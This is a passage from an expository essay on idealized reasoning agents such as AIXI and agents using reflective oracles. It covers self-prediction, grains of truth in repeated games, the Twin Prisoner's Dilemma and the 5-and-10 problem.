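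Having the truth among one's hypotheses does not guarantee sensible behaviour. In another of their examples, two agents repeatedly play Matching Pennies without knowing the game. One cycles through heads, heads, tails. The other always plays heads and wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win every round by playing tails, tails, heads. It never tries this because its initial beliefs give a very high probability to never earning another reward if it stops playing heads.

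### Agents that predict themselves

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge that the 2016 paper did not fully solve the original problem, which concerned repeated games whose rules the players know, and they solve it. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy.

An agent of this kind can estimate its own probabilities by asking the oracle a series of questions, each of which halves the range of possible values. After ten questions, the range is 1/1,024 wide. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the agent avoids the diagonal argument because it cannot determine the value exactly. It can estimate its own probabilities to any precision, but it cannot always determine whether one of them is exactly 0.5, as a program would have to do to contradict itself.

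*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further by removing the division between agent and environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent predicts both, and if the universe it is in is among its hypotheses, its predictions almost certainly converge to the correct probabilities.

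Programs that may run forever need special treatment. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.4, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and otherwise runs forever. A reflective oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Meulemans and colleagues consider this choice arbitrary and offer a different oracle, which answers questions about the agent's own mixture and excludes runs that never produce an output. But with this oracle, all the agents must start with the same weights and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

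Including itself among its hypotheses can change what it is rational for an agent to do. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each would earn more by defecting, whatever the other did, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its twin's will defect. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe can treat their choice as evidence about the twin's, and cooperate.

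Self-knowledge also creates a difficulty that AIXI avoids. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. If it is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability 0, and the expected result of taking the $10 is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Worse, some agents that can prove what they will do can also prove that if they take the $10, they will get nothing. Such an agent then takes the $5, which makes the statement true, because in formal logic any "if" statement with a false first part is true.

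None of this gives a real AI system complete self-knowledge. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents with reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power and must know all the consequences of their beliefs. Wyeth and Hutter think reflective oracles are an excellent approach, but because of these requirements they are unsure how such an agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.

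### An agent and its twin

Of these systems, AIXI comes closest to being a knower that its own knowledge leaves out. But its hypotheses leave out *every* AIXI. If there were two, each would lack an exact description of the other for the same reason it lacked one of itself, while a simpler, computable agent could appear in the hypotheses of both. Whether AIXI's hypotheses can include something depends on how hard it is to compute, not on who is representing it. With reflective oracles, the agent and its twin are also on equal terms, as two programs among many.

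The limits specific to the system itself are narrower. A reasoner cannot know both that a program captures all the arithmetic the reasoner can establish and that everything the reasoner can establish is true, as in the case of Ann and program M. A system that always makes a definite forecast will also be wrong about a contrary agent that contains the system and defies its forecast. A system subject to both limits could still have a complete copy of its own program.

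Demski and Garrabrant also point out that an agent learning about a world that contains itself must connect what it finds by introspection with a hypothesis that describes the world from outside. They compare such hypotheses to Nagel's view from nowhere. The twins in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma are in the position of Lewis's two gods, since neither can work out from a complete description of their universe which twin it is. This gap does not come from a diagonal argument. Neither twin needs the missing information to choose well, because the same history leads both to the same choice. If the twins were robots, one facing an open door and the other a closed one, each would need to know which it was before moving forward, and could find out by looking at the door.
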